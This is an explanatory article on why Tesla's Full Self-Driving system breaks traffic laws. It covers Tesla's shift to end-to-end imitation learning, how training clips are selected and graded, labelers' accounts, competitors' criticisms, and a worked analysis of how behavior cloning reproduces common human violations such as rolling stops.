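# Traffic-law violations in Tesla Full Self-Driving and what it learns from human drivers

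## How FSD came to learn from human drivers

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells for its electric cars. It steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while a person in the driver's seat watches and stays ready to take over. Tesla called it FSD (Beta) until the spring of 2024. Around the same time, version 12 of the software replaced a large body of hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video of people driving.

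Human drivers roll through stop signs, speed and force their way into gaps, and a network that copies them may learn these habits along with their skill. But a car can also break the law because its software misread a signal, or because its maker built in a setting that allows the violation. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how FSD works and how Tesla developed it.

### What FSD does, and who answers for it

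The driver enters a destination and switches the system on, and the car attempts the whole trip. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, the car follows curves, stops at intersections and gets through them, turns left and right, negotiates roundabouts, and enters and leaves highways. It changes lanes without asking for confirmation. It uses eight cameras to view the road, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier the company compiled to win approval in Europe. Another camera in the cabin monitors the driver. If the driver ignores repeated warnings and does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop.

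Even so, FSD is at Level 2 of the scale that engineers and regulators use for driving automation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, sums up Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". The system can control steering and speed at the same time, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. At Level 3 the system drives, and a human must take over on request. At Level 4 the people in the car are only passengers, but the car works only within a limited area. TechSpot gives Waymo's driverless cars as an example. Level 5 cars also drive themselves, but without the limit on area.

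A car's level on this scale records how the maker divides the work between person and machine, not how well the car drives. Tesla relies on this point, quoting the engineering standard's statement that a level expresses "the design intention for the feature". *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on the subject, argues that a system could be almost indistinguishable from a robotaxi and still be Level 2, because its manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Even if FSD handled a thousand intersections in a row without help, the person in the driver's seat would still be responsible at the next one.

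NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation of FSD's traffic violations in October 2025, holds the driver of a Level 2 system fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic laws. Tesla's manual likewise makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and for deciding whether to stop at an intersection or continue through it. The California Highway Patrol repeated the principle in October 2026, after a Tesla entered a closed stretch of freeway and hit a patrol car with two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed this when Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Germany's transport ministry also holds the driver responsible and objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" for that reason. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving'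 name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

The human gets the ticket, which largely settles the legal question but doesn't explain why the car made the illegal move. In the engineering sense, a "violation" by FSD is a maneuver that breaks traffic law while the system controls the car, whoever pays the fine.

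### From written rules to recorded driving

For years Tesla's driving software followed rules, as Walter Isaacson describes in a passage of his biography *Elon Musk* that Philip Greenspun reproduces on his blog. The software first identified lane markings, pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals in the camera images. It then applied rules such as stopping at red lights, not crossing double-yellow lines into oncoming traffic, and entering an intersection only when no car was coming fast enough to hit the Tesla. Tesla's engineers wrote and kept revising hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code to make these rules work in complicated situations.

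Version 11 was the last major release to handle city streets this way. Its first build was released on 11 November 2022 and customers began to get it at the end of February 2023, according to a post by the tracking service Teslascope, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla employees get FSD beta v12.2.1 ahead of wide v12 release* (2024). A fuller rollout to regular testers followed on 8 March 2023, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Beta 11.3.1 for Regular Testers [Release Notes]* (2023). That release also brought FSD to highways, so the same vision and planning software handled both highways and city streets.

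Hand-written rules make mistakes easier to trace. If a car that uses them drives through a red light, an engineer can in principle find the relevant rule, check whether the vision software reported a red light, and determine whether the rule or the vision software failed.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of FSD in a livestreamed drive in Palo Alto on 25 August 2023. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". He said no line of code told the car to slow for a speed bump or stop at a stop sign. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), repeat the figure and describe "a single end-to-end neural network" for city streets. "End-to-end" means that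 one network turns camera images into driving, with no separate layer of written rules in between. Researchers call the function that turns what a car senses into an action or a path its policy. People had written most of the policy in version 11, but version 12 learned its policy through training.

The figure of 300,000 lines is Tesla's own. The change mainly affected how the car makes decisions, since Tesla already used neural networks for vision. It was also somewhat more gradual than the version numbers suggest. Isaacson quotes a Tesla engineer, Dhaval Shroff, describing a stage at which the car's path depended on rules and "also" on a network that had learned from human examples, and Tesla Oracle dates the beginning of the shift to 2020.

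Tesla released version 12 to employees on 24 November 2023 and to the first customer on 21 January 2024, according to Teslarati's timeline. Wider release came in March. CleanTechnica's *At Last* (2024), written by an owner who had used the beta daily for about two years, describes receiving version 12.3 on 24 March, still labelled "Beta". Tesla dropped the label with version 12.3.3, according to Not a Tesla App. On the first-quarter earnings call, Musk said around 1.8 million vehicles had version 12, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). Tesla's *Q1 2024 Update* (2024) includes a footnote under the product's new name stating that the system requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous.

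Tesla moved highway driving from hand-written commands to the end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, a car with an early build of version 12 could follow a learned policy in town and switch to the older code on the freeway. A report of highway speeding from the summer of 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what FSD learned from human drivers, even if the car was running version 12.

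Later releases have kept the end-to-end design. Version 14 arrived in October 2025, and version 15 began to reach US cars on 21 November 2026. Tesla describes version 15 as an upgrade to every part of the end-to-end network, and the driver must still watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026).

### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded examples of someone doing the task. Each recorded stretch of driving is called a demonstration. In the simplest form, behavior cloning, the network learns to predict what the human did in each recorded situation.

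The network learns to handle yellow lights from recordings of drivers, without anyone giving it a definition of a yellow light. In one recording, the light turns yellow while the car is still some way short of the line, and the driver brakes and stops. In another, the driver is closer, or in more of a hurry, and drives through. During training, the network receives the video up to the moment the driver responds and produces an action, such as gentle braking. The training software compares this with what the driver did and adjusts the network slightly to bring its next output closer. After enough repetitions over enough clips, the network's output resembles the way people generally handle yellow lights, including at junctions that appear in none of the recordings.

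The law on yellow lights affects this training only through the behavior of the drivers who obeyed it. If most of the recorded drivers had sped up to beat the red, the network would learn to speed up, and this would count as success, because plain copying is judged only by how closely the network matches the drivers. The network also never copies the drivers exactly. At a junction unlike any in the recordings, it still has to produce some action, which may be one that no recorded driver would have taken.

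Isaacson calls the method "human imitation" because the network chooses a path based on what people did in thousands of similar situations. By early 2023 the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well and became very good after about a million and a half. Tesla selects which recordings to use, and its claim to copy only good driving is central to its defense of the method. In the European dossier, which draws on driving data from 2025, Tesla still describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists the handling of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties of this learning". In other words, Tesla is telling regulators that FSD's ability to follow traffic law comes largely from examples. The company gives this as a reason why the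 system does not fit regulations built around fixed rules.

### Copied, mistaken and permitted violations

A copied violation is a breach of traffic law that the policy reproduces because its demonstrations contain it. Musk's livestream showed a likely example, in which the Model S slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. According to Kothari, Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 percent of people in the data Tesla had analyzed actually stop at stop signs. A policy that accurately copied those drivers would roll through too. The video doesn't prove that this is what happened, because a car that detected the sign late might look much the same.

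In a mistaken violation, the system misreads the scene or chooses badly rather than copying a habit from the demonstrations. On the same drive, the system appeared confused at a traffic light and almost ran the red before Musk intervened. People do run red lights, mostly just after the yellow ends, but few see a red light and set off anyway, so confusion is a more likely explanation than imitation. The reported red-light and wrong-lane violations that prompted the federal investigation may also have been mistakes, though NHTSA did not name a cause when it opened the case.

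A permitted violation is a breach of traffic law that the maker's settings or design decisions allow. For example, Tesla's manual describes a setting called Speed Offset that lets the driver set the car's maximum speed to a fixed percentage above the detected limit. Speeding with this setting on is not evidence of a flaw in the training data, because Tesla chose to offer the setting and could offer it even on a car trained only on drivers who kept to the limit.

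Each kind of violation needs a different fix. To fix a copied violation, Tesla has to change the training examples, either by removing clips that show the habit or by adding enough clips that don't. According to Tesla Oracle, Musk described this kind of fix during the livestream, saying that when version 12 makes a bad decision, Tesla supplies more video from good drivers. A mistaken violation calls for better perception or planning, because a network that mistakes a red light for a green one will go at the wrong moment even if it learned only from careful drivers. With an end-to-end network, Tesla may well fix this with more data too, but it needs clips of signals that are hard to read. A permitted violation can be fixed without retraining, but someone at Tesla or a regulator has to decide that the car may no longer do it.

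One incident can also have several causes, most clearly when the car is speeding. The maximum speed in FSD is only a ceiling, and Tesla tells owners that it does not determine how fast the system drives below it. A car doing 45 in a 35 zone may be speeding both because a setting allowed 45 and because the network learned from people who drive at 45 on similar roads. If the car then misreads a signal and cannot stop in time, the setting, the learned behavior and the misreading have all contributed to the crash. Investigators who see only the crash cannot easily separate these causes, and with version 12 they no longer have a written rule to inspect.

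Comparing software versions can help show whether FSD learned a violation from human drivers. If the violation was just as common under version 11's hand-written rules, imitation probably doesn't explain much of it. This check is rough because Tesla introduced learned planning gradually, and because a new version can commit the same violation for a different reason.

Permitted violations are the easiest of the three kinds to explain, because Tesla documents the settings that allow them. The dispute is mainly about the other two, and whether Tesla's way of choosing training examples is enough to prevent them.

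Tesla says it trains on people who handled a situation well, so that the network learns good driving rather than average driving. On this view, lawful behavior emerges from those examples, and failures should be corrected by training on better ones.

The opposing view is that selecting good drivers cannot rid the training data of violations, because careful and skilled drivers also roll through stop signs at empty intersections and exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. A model that copies them will break the law where they do, and more reliably as the copying improves.

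The remaining view is that most of the serious violations are errors. The car misreads a light or a lane marking, or picks a path that hardly any recorded driver would have chosen. If so, Tesla's cars could still run red lights even if the company removed every bad habit from its training data.

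## Tesla's case: copy only good driving

Tesla answers the worry about bad habits by saying that FSD learns only from driving worth copying. In the passage of Isaacson's biography that Greenspun reproduces, Dhaval Shroff, one of the engineers behind the new planner, answers the question of whether a network that learns from people would be merely as good as the average driver: "No, because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well."

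Shroff's claim is about situations, which makes it stronger than a promise to copy good drivers. Even careful people break traffic law, but Tesla can select individual clips instead of whole drivers. It can keep the clip in which a habitual speeder waits for a pedestrian and discard the one in which a careful driver drifts over a solid line. With enough recordings, it could in principle combine many people's better moments into a driver unlike any one of them. Such a driver would improve on the worst human drivers, who "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun", as Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, June 2026). He said FSD won't put anyone in that situation.

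Tesla prefers examples to rules partly because its engineers found that they couldn't write down what people want from a driver. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision, gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle. Braking too late is uncomfortable, braking too early slows the trip, and the right moment depends on speed and circumstance. He says that no single formula captured this, but that recordings of people braking well already show when to brake.

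Full Self-Driving is supposed to learn to obey traffic laws in the same way, and Tesla tells European regulators that it does. This is reasonable to expect for rules that nearly everyone follows, such as stopping at red lights and staying on the correct side of the road.

Tesla can also point to its 2025 figures, in which cars on FSD triggered automatic emergency braking 74 to 84 percent less often than Teslas that people drove themselves with the usual safety features on. They also had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. Tesla concedes that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, any of which may affect where owners choose to switch FSD on. Still, a network that had learned to copy the worst human driving would be unlikely to produce results like these, even with a person supervising it.

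### How a clip reaches the training set

Tesla has described parts of the selection, at different times and to different audiences, and the parts fit together roughly as follows.

The recordings come from customers' cars. Elluswamy estimates the fleet could produce 500 years of driving every day, far more than Tesla could store. Most of it is useless for training because it shows people driving down a highway with nothing happening. In an earlier talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, February 2026), he says it would be a tremendous waste to collect everything and filter it afterwards. Tesla therefore first decides what to look for, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road, and collects matching clips.

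Elluswamy lists several ways to find them. Engineers can define an explicit trigger, a condition that marks a stretch of driving as worth keeping. They can use a small neural network that recognizes one kind of scene. They can also keep cases where the driving network's prediction differed from what happened. He says these methods give Tesla the right amount of data and "the right quality".

All three methods mainly find unusual driving, which isn't necessarily good driving. The third can even favor bad examples. If a network has learned to wait at a certain kind of junction and a human driver doesn't wait, the mismatch makes the clip stand out. A person or another program still has to decide whether the human or the network was right.

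In Isaacson's account, human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, made that decision by grading the clips. Musk's instruction was to pick out what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met this standard. The National (2023) reports that Tesla counted 675 data labelers in Buffalo in February 2023, up 54 percent in six months, although the company was increasingly automating the work and had closed another labeling center in San Mateo, California, in 2022.

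Isaacson reports thresholds of a million and a million and a half training clips, but these don't show how many clips the graders rejected along the way. The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with his figure of 10 million frames, which spread over a million clips would be ten frames per clip, less than a second of ordinary video. Perhaps Tesla used only a few frames from each clip. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, which summarizes the same account, gives the figure as 10 million clips, not frames. That would fit the thresholds better, but it may be a slip.

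A tenth of the Buffalo staff could have graded a million and a half clips, at a minute each, in about ten weeks. But people couldn't grade the whole stream. Five hundred years of driving is about 4.4 million hours, and 675 people working eight-hour days get through 5,400 hours a day. Software has to do nearly all of the choosing before a person sees anything, so the standard built into that software matters at least as much as Musk's instruction to the graders. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy explains the software's part and doesn't mention human graders.

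### Simulation and rewards

Since the biography came out, Tesla has added a good deal to plain copying. Elluswamy explains that this was necessary because a network can closely match what recorded drivers did and still drive badly when it controls the car. A recording continues as the human drove it, whatever the network would have done, but on the road each of the network's actions changes what it sees next, so a small error can lead to a situation that no recorded driver was in.

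Tesla's remedy is a second network that acts as a simulator. It takes recent video and an action, such as a turn of the wheel, and generates the video that the car's eight cameras would record next. The driving network responds to that video, the simulator generates more, and this loop can run for minutes. Engineers use it to replay old failures. In one, FSD had passed too close to a pedestrian, and Elluswamy shows a newer network moving aside earlier in the same scene.

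Even clips of terrible driving are useful for training the simulator, because it only has to learn what follows from an action. "You don't need optimal driving," Elluswamy says of this training set. In June 2026, he told another audience that the simulator and the driving network can learn from the same datasets. Taken literally, this would mean that the driving network also trains on the bad clips. He was probably talking about the format, since both networks need video paired with the driver's actions, but Tesla hasn't explained how it separates the data for the two uses.

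The simulator also makes reinforcement learning practical. In this method, the network drives and the training software rewards or penalizes the result instead of comparing it with a human's choice. At a talk in February 2026, Elluswamy told an audience member that Tesla penalizes collisions in the simulator, and that either a model or an explicit collision check can supply the penalty. In the same talk, he defined the correct action more broadly than Shroff does, as the one that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward".

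Tesla's release notes are consistent with this. The version 14.3 notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), announce an upgrade to the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of training. A fuller copy in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* credits "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet" with better handling of complicated traffic lights, including when to stop for a yellow. It also mentions added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals. The notes for a June release, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), repeat the RL item and claim a better understanding of traffic signs.

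This strengthens Tesla's case in one respect. A network that only copies can at best match its examples, while one that also learns from penalties can stop doing something that every recorded driver did. But penalties correct only the behavior they cover. A collision penalty doesn't discourage an illegal turn on an empty street, because the car hits nothing. The traffic-light item suggests that Tesla's rewards cover at least some traffic laws, but the company hasn't published what the rewards are.

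It also makes violations harder to diagnose. When a recent version of FSD breaks a traffic law, the cause may be a human habit in the training clips or a reward that favored the illegal move.

### What the labelers describe

For a May 2026 investigation, Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters interviewed nine former data labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reprinted the article. The labelers' job differed somewhat from the one in Isaacson's book. Hundreds of workers in a Utah office reviewed video from cars with FSD switched on, so they were mostly judging the software's driving rather than a customer's. They marked good and bad driving and escalated problems to the engineers.

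This supports part of what Tesla says. The company does pay people to tell good driving from bad, and their findings can reach the people who train the network. Five former employees said that some teams worked specifically on FSD's trouble with school buses. Three described a group in Palo Alto that reviewed near-misses of pedestrians and needed special permissions because the footage was so sensitive.

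Four of the former employees said that higher-ups often started projects in reaction to news reports or social media posts. One project dealt with sunlight that obscures the cameras, after an online video showed the reflection from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Another dealt with railroad crossings, after reports that Teslas on FSD had failed to stop at them. Five people said that priorities shifted with directives from Musk and the engineers, in a department with low pay and constant turnover. In the months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the Utah staff doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly.

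A company that reacts to publicity will fix the failures people film, but ordinary lawbreaking rarely makes a good video. Five of the labelers said engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority.

The accounts also conflict with one of Elluswamy's arguments for a single large network. In his June 2026 talk, he says that training on everything at once avoids the problem of fixing one behavior and breaking another. Two former labelers remembered that before the Austin launch, each update improved some behaviors and made others worse. Tesla may have solved this problem in the year between the launch and the talk.

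The labelers' evidence has limits. Reuters didn't see the videos. Tesla assigned the labelers their clips, so they couldn't know how often the failures occurred across the fleet. People who spend their days reviewing mistakes will also probably form a low opinion of the driver. Tesla didn't answer Reuters's detailed questions.

In September 2024 Business Insider reported on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labeled clips from customers' cars, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. A single batch could include clips from several countries, so the workers had to keep track of each country's road rules. Quartz quotes the report as saying that seven of them said Tesla at times took a relaxed view of those rules. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs forbidding a U-turn or a right turn on red, so they wouldn't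 train the system to obey those signs. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) quotes a former worker who thought the aim was for the car to drive "like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

If that is right, Tesla knowingly left some traffic law out of its labels. But the worker was guessing at the reason ("I think the idea is"), and it may have been more ordinary. Many such signs apply only at certain hours or to certain lanes, and Tesla may have wanted to handle them separately. The accounts also don't date the instruction. It may date from the years of hand-written rules, when Tesla used labels to teach the car to recognize objects, not to grade driving. Still, the accounts make it hard to assume that everyone who labeled clips at Tesla took "good driving" to mean "legal driving".

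### A good grade and a legal one

Musk's standard of a five-star Uber driver doesn't rule out illegal driving, because passengers rate drivers on comfort, courtesy and getting there. A five-star driver doesn't brake hard or frighten anyone, but she may well drive a little over the limit or stop in a bus lane to let a passenger out at the door. Few passengers would take away a star for either, and some might complain if a driver made them late by strictly obeying the law.

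It is unknown whether Tesla's graders allowed for this. Tesla hasn't published its grading criteria or the share of clips it rejects. It also hasn't said how often two graders give the same clip the same grade, which is the usual check on whether a standard like "five-star" has a definite meaning. Most importantly, it hasn't said whether graders check legality, for example by comparing the car's speed with the posted limit or looking for a sign that forbids the turn.

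The last omission matters most. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 recorded drivers at a quiet junction turn right on red past a sign that forbids it. If the graders ignore the sign and accept half of all clips, illegal turns still make up 60 percent of the accepted clips, however strict the graders are about everything else. If they check for the sign, reject nine in ten of the illegal turns and keep eight in ten of the lawful waits, the share falls to about 16 percent. A network that always picks the most common action would then wait, while one that reproduced the mixture would turn illegally about one time in six. But a driver who waits at an empty junction can look hesitant. If the graders accept 60 percent of the confident turns and only 40 percent of the waits, the share of illegal turns rises to 69 percent. Selecting for good driving can therefore reduce lawbreaking, leave it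 unchanged or increase it, depending on what the graders count as good.

Tesla's own demonstrations and examples suggest that it doesn't count every breach of a rule as bad driving. When Shroff demonstrated the learned planner to Musk, the car steered through trash bins, debris and upturned traffic cones. Teslarati reports as an advantage that the planner could avoid obstacles even if it had to break some rules. In all three of his talks, Elluswamy used the example of a car that crosses to the oncoming side of a two-way road to get around a large puddle. He weighs the puddle against the chance of meeting another vehicle, notes that the view is clear, and concludes that "you should definitely go into the oncoming side". Most drivers would agree, and the move is lawful on many roads, but he doesn't consider what the line markings allow. In the European dossier, Tesla goes further and asks regulators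 to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit where the surrounding traffic makes that appropriate.

This is a reasonable view of driving. Police officers and driving instructors also tolerate a sensible swerve around an obstacle. But even if Tesla fully keeps its promise to copy only good driving, it could still copy some unlawful driving.

Most of the results that Tesla cites also fail to measure whether the car obeys the law. They cover emergency braking, harsh acceleration and collisions, which are measures of danger and discomfort, and a car can do well on all of them while breaking the law every day. Two results in the dossier come closer to measuring legality. Tesla reports that cars on FSD use their turn signals more than human drivers do. Signaling is a legal duty in most places and people neglect it, so the network seems to obey the law better than the average driver in this respect.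 Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each at a traffic light, roundabout, crosswalk or similar feature. It counted no safety-critical events, but only 99.2 percent of the intersection tests were passes. A car could evidently fail without endangering anyone, so Tesla's testers must have been judging something besides danger, which may include legality.

Elluswamy says that Tesla first shipped the software in China with "literally zero China data", and he takes its success on narrow mountain roads there as proof that the network has learned the essence of driving. Skills such as judging a gap or backing up for an oncoming car may well carry over from one country to another. But better grading wouldn't teach the network a local traffic rule that no recorded driver has ever had to follow. The network would need to get that rule from a map, a sign that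 it can read, or an instruction from its engineers.

Outsiders could test much of Tesla's claim with a few thousand randomly chosen clips that were accepted for training and the traffic laws that applied in each place. The European dossier includes a video with a sample of training clips, but Tesla picked them for a showcase, so outsiders can't tell from them how often the chosen drivers broke the law on ordinary streets.

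## The case that imitation passes on human lawbreaking

The most detailed criticism of copying human drivers comes from companies that compete with Tesla. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua run Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Three weeks after Musk's livestream, their article *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023) compared Tesla's new method with the training of large language models. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in text from a large part of the internet, so it picks up whatever people tend to write. In a later, second stage, people rank its answers and train it to prefer the better ones.

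*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a later set of slides by the same two men, applies this to traffic law. It says that a network that learns to predict what a human driver would do next prefers "common & incorrect" to "rare & correct". The main example is the rolling stop. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, so the full stop is correct but rare. The slides also list rude drivers who cut in line, and reckless drivers.

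Chris Urmson, who heads the self-driving truck company Aurora, uses the same example in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024). He predicts that companies relying on a pure end-to-end network will end up adding code to the network's output to suppress one bad habit after another. One such patch would force the car to stop at stop signs "rather than mimicking the common human behavior of rolling through them". He therefore expects that any system sold as end-to-end either isn't purely end-to-end now or won't remain so.

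CleanTechnica's opinion piece *Tesla FSD Training* (2022) made a similar objection before version 12 existed. It says the best driving instructors teach their pupils to behave like rule-based automatons, and argues that a network can't learn this by mimicking a million people "all following their own rules". The writer accepts that good drivers sometimes break rules, but says there are rules for doing that safely too. He proposed scoring every training example against the rules of a well-behaved automaton.

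Mobileye and Aurora sell alternatives to Tesla's approach, so their executives have a reason to dwell on its weaknesses. They argue mainly from how the training works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite evidence on FSD's performance, including Musk's livestream, which they say showed roughly one failure an hour, and their slides use public tracking data on version 12.5. But these figures measure how often the system fails, not whether it copies illegal habits. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA gives the same basic description of the software in these cars, saying it guesses the next steering input much as a language model guesses the next word. But she worries about bad guesses in unfamiliar situations and doesn't claim that cars inherit lawbreaking. The argument for inherited lawbreaking therefore depends mostly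 on the mathematics of copying, which anyone can check.

### What the training objective rewards

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, put behavior cloning into a formula. Given recorded pairs of a situation and an expert's action, training looks for the policy with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action. If the actions fall into separate categories, such as "stop" and "roll", the usual loss is cross-entropy, and the objective is:

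minimize −E[log π(a|s)]

Here s is the situation, a is what the human did, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives that action in that situation. E is the average over all recorded pairs of s and a. If the policy gave the human's action a probability of one, the loss for that clip is zero. The loss rises to about 0.69 at a probability of one half and about 4.6 at one in a hundred, and it is infinite at a probability of zero.

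The policy can't avoid these losses by giving every action a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. If a fraction p of drivers obey the law in some situation and the policy obeys it with probability q, the average loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q). Raising q lowers the loss on the clips of lawful drivers and increases it on the others. The two effects balance only when q equals p.

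The result is the same with any number of possible actions. The average loss is the sum of two parts. The first measures how unpredictable the human drivers are, which training can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the policy's distribution of actions and the drivers', and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. The best possible policy under this objective therefore takes each action as often as people do in the same situation, whether or not the action is legal.

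A real network gets close to this optimum only where it has enough examples. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* describes a model that already captures the true probabilities for common inputs but still has too little to learn from for rare ones. If a kind of junction turns up once in a million training steps, ten million steps contain about ten examples of it. An ordinary stop sign is a common input even if a full stop is a rare response to it. The mathematical argument that a network copies people accurately is therefore most reliable in everyday situations, which are also where people have their everyday bad habits. In unusual situations, the network may fail to learn even what most people do.

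Some driving networks output a continuous quantity, such as a speed. Rahmani and colleagues give squared error as the typical loss for these networks, and the policy that minimizes it outputs the average of what the drivers did. If five drivers in a thousand stop and the rest roll through at 6 mph, the policy would roll through every time at the average speed of 5.97 mph.

### A thousand stop signs

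Suppose, in round numbers, that Tesla collects 1,000 clips of cars reaching a stop sign. In 5 of them the driver comes to a full stop, and in the rest the driver slows down and rolls through. The junctions all look alike, so the clips give the network no basis for behaving differently at one than at another.

After training with the cross-entropy loss, the policy gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 percent. Its average loss is about 0.03, where lower is better. A policy that stopped fully 99 percent of the time would have an average loss of about 4.6, roughly 145 times as high, even though it would obey the law far more often. If training started from that law-abiding policy, it would steadily turn it into one that rolls through stops.

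The car's next move depends on how the software turns probabilities into an action. If it samples, picking each action as often as its probability indicates, the car stops fully at one in 200 stop signs. If it always picks the most likely action, the car never stops fully, even though five of the drivers it learned from did.

Picking the best-scoring option is a common design. In *AI Alignment* (2024), Urmson's colleague Drew Bagnell describes how Aurora's trucks generate many possible maneuvers several times a second, score them and follow the highest-scoring one. Aurora trains the ranking on expert human driving to favor the maneuvers that people would most probably choose, and adds fixed rules. Tesla tells European regulators that FSD chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which could describe either kind of selection or something in between.

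Now suppose that Tesla has people grade the clips before training. They pass 90 percent of the full stops and 80 percent of the rolls, because a smooth roll looks like competent driving. That leaves 4.5 full stops on average and 796 rolls, so rejecting nearly 200 clips raises the share of full stops only from 0.5 percent to about 0.56 percent. The car still stops fully only about once in 178 times if it samples its actions from what it learned, and never if it always takes the most likely action.

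Tesla could also keep all the clips and give the rare ones more weight. For full stops to count as much as rolls, the training software would have to count each full stop 199 times. The network would then train on the same five junctions repeatedly, and could learn details irrelevant to stopping, such as a parked van or wet pavement. Or Tesla could keep only the full stops. That would solve the problem in this example but discard 99.5 percent of the clips, which also contain useful driving, since most of those 995 people presumably checked for cross traffic and steered correctly through the junction.

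The assumption that the junctions all look alike matters too, because the policy copies what people do in each situation, and drivers who stop fully often have a reason. Suppose that four of the five stopped because another car was crossing in front of them. The network then has only one example of a full stop at an empty junction. It may learn to stop only when a car is crossing, though the sign requires a full stop either way. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) calls the general problem causal confusion, in which a model learns cues that accompany good behavior but don't cause it.

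### How often people break the rules

How much lawbreaking a network would inherit depends on how often people break each rule. Some counts of highway violations come from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German traffic. Its 60 recordings, filmed at 25 frames a second, cover more than 110,500 vehicles. Drivers generally don't know that a drone is filming them, so they have little reason to behave better than usual.

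*Traffic Rule Violations Simulation*, an online summary of a master's thesis, describes an analysis of 2,500 of these vehicles' paths. The thesis translated three traffic rules into a formal language that a computer can check against a recorded path. The rules were to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, not to brake without need, and to stay within the speed limit. Only about 37 percent of the vehicles obeyed every rule checked. But no single rule had a violation rate above 38 percent, even the speed and following-distance rules, which are easy to break.

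A policy that samples from this traffic would break some rule in most of its clips, as the drivers did. A policy that takes the most likely action could do much better. For each rule, most drivers complied, so always doing what most people do would often mean complying with all of them. Copying can therefore produce a policy that is more law-abiding than most of the people it learned from, as long as they break different rules at different moments. This is a point in Tesla's favor, but the opposite happens at the stop sign, where the most likely action is illegal.

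In some situations, most drivers probably do break a rule, even if the averages don't show it. On an open road, for example, nearly everyone may drive 10 mph over the limit, even if most drivers across all the recordings keep to it.

The thesis also gives a lower figure, from its training experiments. These used 33,079 recorded scenes of 7 to 24 seconds and excluded cars that had the road largely to themselves, along with other unsuitable cases. In 14.7 percent of the human driving used for comparison, the car came closer to the vehicle ahead than the distance rule allows. That rate covers only a few seconds of driving, so the share of people who follow too closely at least once during a commute must be much higher.

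These figures are weak evidence about American drivers. They come from a student's summary of their own thesis, and German motorways have no general speed limit. Highways also have no stop signs or traffic lights, so the figures don't cover those violations, and none of the three rules is about merging. Close following and aggressive merging both involve accepting a small gap, but a driver can do one without the other.

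Tesla's critics rely on common experience for their claims about junctions. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz write that most drivers roll through stop signs, and Urmson calls the habit common, but none of them gives a count. If full stops make up 0.5 percent of stops, the figure Elluswamy mentioned during the livestream, the habit is nearly universal, though Tesla hasn't explained how it defined a stop. The definition could matter a great deal, because a car that slows to 1 mph seems stopped to most passengers but hasn't legally stopped.

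Other violations are also hard to define. The measured share of drivers who speed depends heavily on whether researchers count everyone going at least 1 mph over the limit or only those going at least 10 mph over. For forced merges, researchers have to choose how small the gap must be, or how hard the car behind must brake, for a merge to count as forced.

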